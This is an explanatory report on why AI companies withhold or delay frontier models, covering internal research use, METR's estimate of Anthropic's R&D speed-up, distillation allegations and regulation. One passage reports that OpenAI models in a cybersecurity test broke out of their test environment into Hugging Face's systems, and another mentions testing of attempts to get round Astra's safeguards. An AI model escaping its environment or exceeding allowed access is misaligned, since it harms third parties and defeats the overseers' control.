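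On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The release began less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts the delay to parts of the model's development and release at "several weeks".

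OpenAI separated Astra's most dangerous abilities from the rest, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else got a more cautious version. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

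OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales, but the delay had no obvious lasting effect on its position. Astra was still level with Google's newest large model at the end of September. The model seems to have been good enough that OpenAI could delay it for a few weeks without falling behind.

The training pauses had a different cause. Earlier in the summer, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it made its systems more secure.

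Astra's developer kept some larger training runs for future versions of the model on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Some smaller runs were still on hold when it announced Astra's release. These pauses may have delayed later models, but they did not keep a finished model from customers.

Anthropic did not slow its overall development while OpenAI was slowing down. One AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic could gain a decisive advantage if it continued while its main rivals held back. Worry about falling behind gives each company a reason to keep its pauses short.

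### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic also slowed down. On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said no incident had prompted them. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, so it could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

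Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The pause resembled the restriction on Mythos Preview, but it applied to new models in general and had no end date. Customers could keep using models already released.

More unusually, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, which is one of the most valuable uses of such a model. In February, its staff had started using Mythos Preview after a 24-hour check and kept using it while almost everyone else waited.

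The six-week training delay may do little for the public. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small if Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals do not slow down. The delay could hurt Anthropic more than it helps the public, since six weeks is at least twice as long as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had kept first place that autumn.

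## How does an unreleased AI model differ from an unreleased product?

An AI model is easier to hold back than a camera, because the company loses sales but can still use the model in its own work. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before any customer could. Kodak's 1989 camera earned nothing while it went unsold, and it could not help Kodak's engineers design a better one.

Other differences make a model harder to withhold. No AI company has the control over its customers that AT&T had over anyone who wanted to connect a device to a telephone line. AI companies also need a lot of money for computing.

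### How much an unreleased model helps its developer

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, taken in March, before the company had announced Mythos Preview. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regards staff surveys as weak evidence. Older Claude models, which anyone could buy, would also have provided part of the gain.

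By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

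In that test, somebody has already chosen the goal. To test whether models could choose a good next step themselves, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better, the result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers.

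A model can also be more useful for research than its general scores suggest. According to thezvi, the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of normal progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, though, so newer models do not always do better on this test.

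### Has internal use made Anthropic faster?

Helping individual researchers is different from speeding up a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's general index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

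Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it was withholding knowledge about its research as well as a model.

Anthropic had also been cautious in August, when it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that report. The difference is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it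 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

### Why faster researchers still need computing

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling what each researcher can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its assessment of Anthropic.

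AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source contributed half of the old pace. If computing power keeps growing as it did, better methods must contribute three times as much as before for the overall pace to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

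*rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)*

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work, because the rate grows with the square root of the work. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speedup therefore requires four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, but Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, including that work and computing matter equally.

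If the economic model is even roughly right, an AI company cannot rely on internal use alone. If an AI model made the company's researchers nine times as productive, they would make discoveries only three times as fast unless the company also bought more computing, which sales help pay for.

Xerox's experience also shows that using an invention internally does not guarantee a lasting lead. Its employees used Alto computers for eight years before the company sold a computer based on them, and competitors still caught up. An AI model can help develop its successor more directly than an Alto could, but an AI company's rivals have models that help them too.

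### What does a company gain by not selling?

A company that withholds a model can still use it internally, and the benefits offset some of the lost sales. But they are not a reason to withhold the model, because the company could use it internally while also selling it. To justify the lost sales, withholding has to bring a benefit that the company would not get if it sold the model.

A company short of chips might learn more by keeping a model to itself, because chips used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Any company that withholds a model might also benefit because rivals cannot use it in their own research or train their models on its answers.

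A company may also earn money indirectly from a model it withholds. Anthropic's researchers used Model 2 to generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE. Such data can improve a cheaper model that the company sells, so customers may benefit from the withheld model without using it.

An AI company can also reverse a decision to shelve a product more quickly than Xerox could. To release a finished model, it needs enough computing to serve customers and adequate safeguards, but no factory. It could therefore hold the model in reserve until a rival came close. But the safeguards can take time, as Anthropic found with Mythos.

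### How much does distillation give away?

Selling access to a model lets rivals collect its answers and use them for distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026).

The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern.

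People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' development strategy and said it had greatly reduced development time and costs. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

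Some details of the advisory also look doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 and then again from 1 July, and evaluators were testing Kimi K3 that month, so Moonshot must either have collected the data very quickly or used it only late in training. These errors and the odd timing are a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the companies' progress, though they do not show that the companies did none.

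Rivals can't distil a withheld model, but they can still distil any good model that is on sale. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only about four months behind Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Withholding a model therefore protects only the abilities that no model on sale can match.

A company can also sell a model while trying to block distillation. The agencies recommended watching for suspicious patterns of use and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic released Fable 5 with its own defences but described them as "not yet highly robust", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

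Preventing distillation would not stop others from inventing the same thing independently, as GCHQ learned with public-key cryptography. It also would not stop researchers from taking what they know to a competitor, as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper could do when they left Google.

### Can an AI company afford to give up sales?

AT&T could ignore demand for answering machines because its customers had no other telephone company to use. An AI company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to competitors. If Anthropic did this, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google.

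The lost revenue could be large because the industry is growing quickly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. At the eightfold rate, revenue doubles every four months, so a company whose revenue stayed flat for four months while its competitors kept growing at that rate would end up with half the revenue it could have had.

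A company that withheld one model could usually still grow by selling its older ones. How much it loses depends on how many customers would pay for the best model. thezvi notes that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5 by August, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep Model 2 to itself.

AI companies also need revenue to pay for computing, and new models can require much more computing. Todd points to evidence that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Once a company has trained a model, each extra answer costs little by comparison. Adobe's PostScript had a similar cost structure, which gave Adobe good reason to license it widely.

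Investors can pay for computing too, but they expect a return. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported that the company's seven co-founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust would elect most of the board. Public shareholders therefore could not force Anthropic to release a model by voting. They could still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which would make it harder for the company to raise money.

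### Could governments supply the missing control?

Government rules helped AT&T keep other companies' answering machines off the telephone network. A government could do something similar for AI by requiring companies to get its approval before releasing a powerful model.

Such a rule would help a leader keep its advantage only if it also stopped rivals from selling. The American government briefly came close to doing this in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's new models and asked OpenAI to limit its own. But it had no such power over Chinese developers, and it could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

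Export limits on models are hard to apply because a company may not be able to tell foreign users from domestic ones, as Anthropic found that June. A government can also restrict exports of advanced chips, which would slow foreign developers without affecting the leader's domestic rivals. But if chips are scarce, distillation becomes more valuable to foreign companies because it reduces the computing power they need.

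Rules on release could also encourage a company to keep a model for its own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules apply mainly once a company releases a system to outsiders and require little disclosure about internal use. If rules require expensive tests only before a company sells a model, the company can avoid them by using the model only internally.

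The law may already cover AI models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and several colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU laws. They found that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. But authorities would have to interpret the laws that way and find out what companies were doing on their own computers.

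### How a delay uses up a lead

As a simplified example, suppose an AI company is six months ahead of its only close rival and holds back a new model for four months. The rival will match the model after six months, so the company can sell it without competition for two months, instead of the six it would have had by releasing it immediately.

The calculation changes if the leader uses the model to speed up its research. Call the old pace of progress 1, and suppose the leader now moves at pace *a* and the rival at pace *b*. The leader starts with the equivalent of six months of progress at the old pace, so the rival needs 6/*b* months to match the withheld model. After four months, the lead of the company's newest model is:

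*lead = (6 + 4(a − b)) / b months*

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Exclusive sales of the withheld model | Lead of the newest model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | None | 3 months |

A pace of 2 is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The 1.4 is METR's figure for all developers' models together, used here as a rough guess at a rival's pace. At those paces, the company would have only about nine days to sell the withheld model without competition, and its newest model would be no further ahead than when it started.

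In the second row, internal use extends the company's lead from six months to ten, but only because the rival has not sped up. In the last row, both companies have doubled their pace. The rival matches the withheld model a month before that model goes on sale, and the lead falls to three months because the rival now makes the same progress in half the time. Internal use therefore extends a lead only if it speeds up the leader sufficiently more than the rival's own models speed up the rival.

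The table also leaves out the revenue the leader loses by withholding the model. The leader could probably have doubled its pace while selling the model, since its staff would still have been using it. Withholding helps the leader only if it slows the rival or frees enough computing power to make up for the lost revenue.

### Will leaders increasingly keep their best models for research?

Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that AI companies would increasingly use their most advanced models only internally, perhaps for as long as those models were in use. They argued that AI researchers do some of a company's scarcest and most valuable work. A company that could automate this work might gain so much that revenue from customers would "quickly pale in comparison". It would then want to keep competitors from using its models, or even from learning how good they were.

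They also expected a "winner takes all" contest to build artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people. If the first company to build it could gain an unbeatable advantage, getting there first would be worth giving up a few months of sales.

The examples available in 2025 gave this prediction only modest support, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that public evidence was limited. They noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had held back Voice Engine, its speech generator, for more than a year. But OpenAI had used the early Voice Engine partly for safety research, so the delay does not show that it was trying to keep a research advantage.

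Evidence from 2026 is stronger. Anthropic heavily used a model internally that it did not plan to sell, and it removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. Its overall progress also seems to have sped up, largely because of its own models.

The need for revenue, however, is a reason for a company to sell its models. Todd's figures show how quickly a company could fall behind in revenue, which it needs to pay for the computing that research requires. Stix and colleagues also cite the low cost of serving each extra customer as one economic argument for a winner-takes-all market, and a company benefits from that low cost only if it sells its models.

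Amodei has also given a reason other than profit to stay competitive. According to Constantin, he said in October that Anthropic's strategy of encouraging better safety practices works only if the company is at the frontier. A company that gave up too many sales could lose the money it needs to stay there. Competition also seems to have encouraged frequent releases in late 2026, when Google launched four models in seven weeks.

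The disagreement depends largely on whether progress keeps accelerating. Cotra thinks it could, because better models would further speed up the researchers who build the next ones. On a simple extrapolation, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive within a year. If this is right, a small research lead could quickly become a large one, and a company might accept heavy losses to keep its lead.

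Anthropic considers this kind of acceleration possible but also describes a future in which progress stalls because energy or computing runs short. In that case, a company would gain less from making its researchers more productive and more from customers who paid for computing.

An AI company can sell a weaker model, or the same model with safeguards, while its own staff use the best version. This lets the company earn revenue and keep its customers while reserving the model's most valuable or dangerous abilities for itself and selected partners.

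Customers and competitors will still learn something from whatever the company sells. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on answers from the safeguarded Fable 5, but Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at attacking software. One possible reason is that Fable 5's filters kept Moonshot from collecting answers about cyberattacks. Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos 5.
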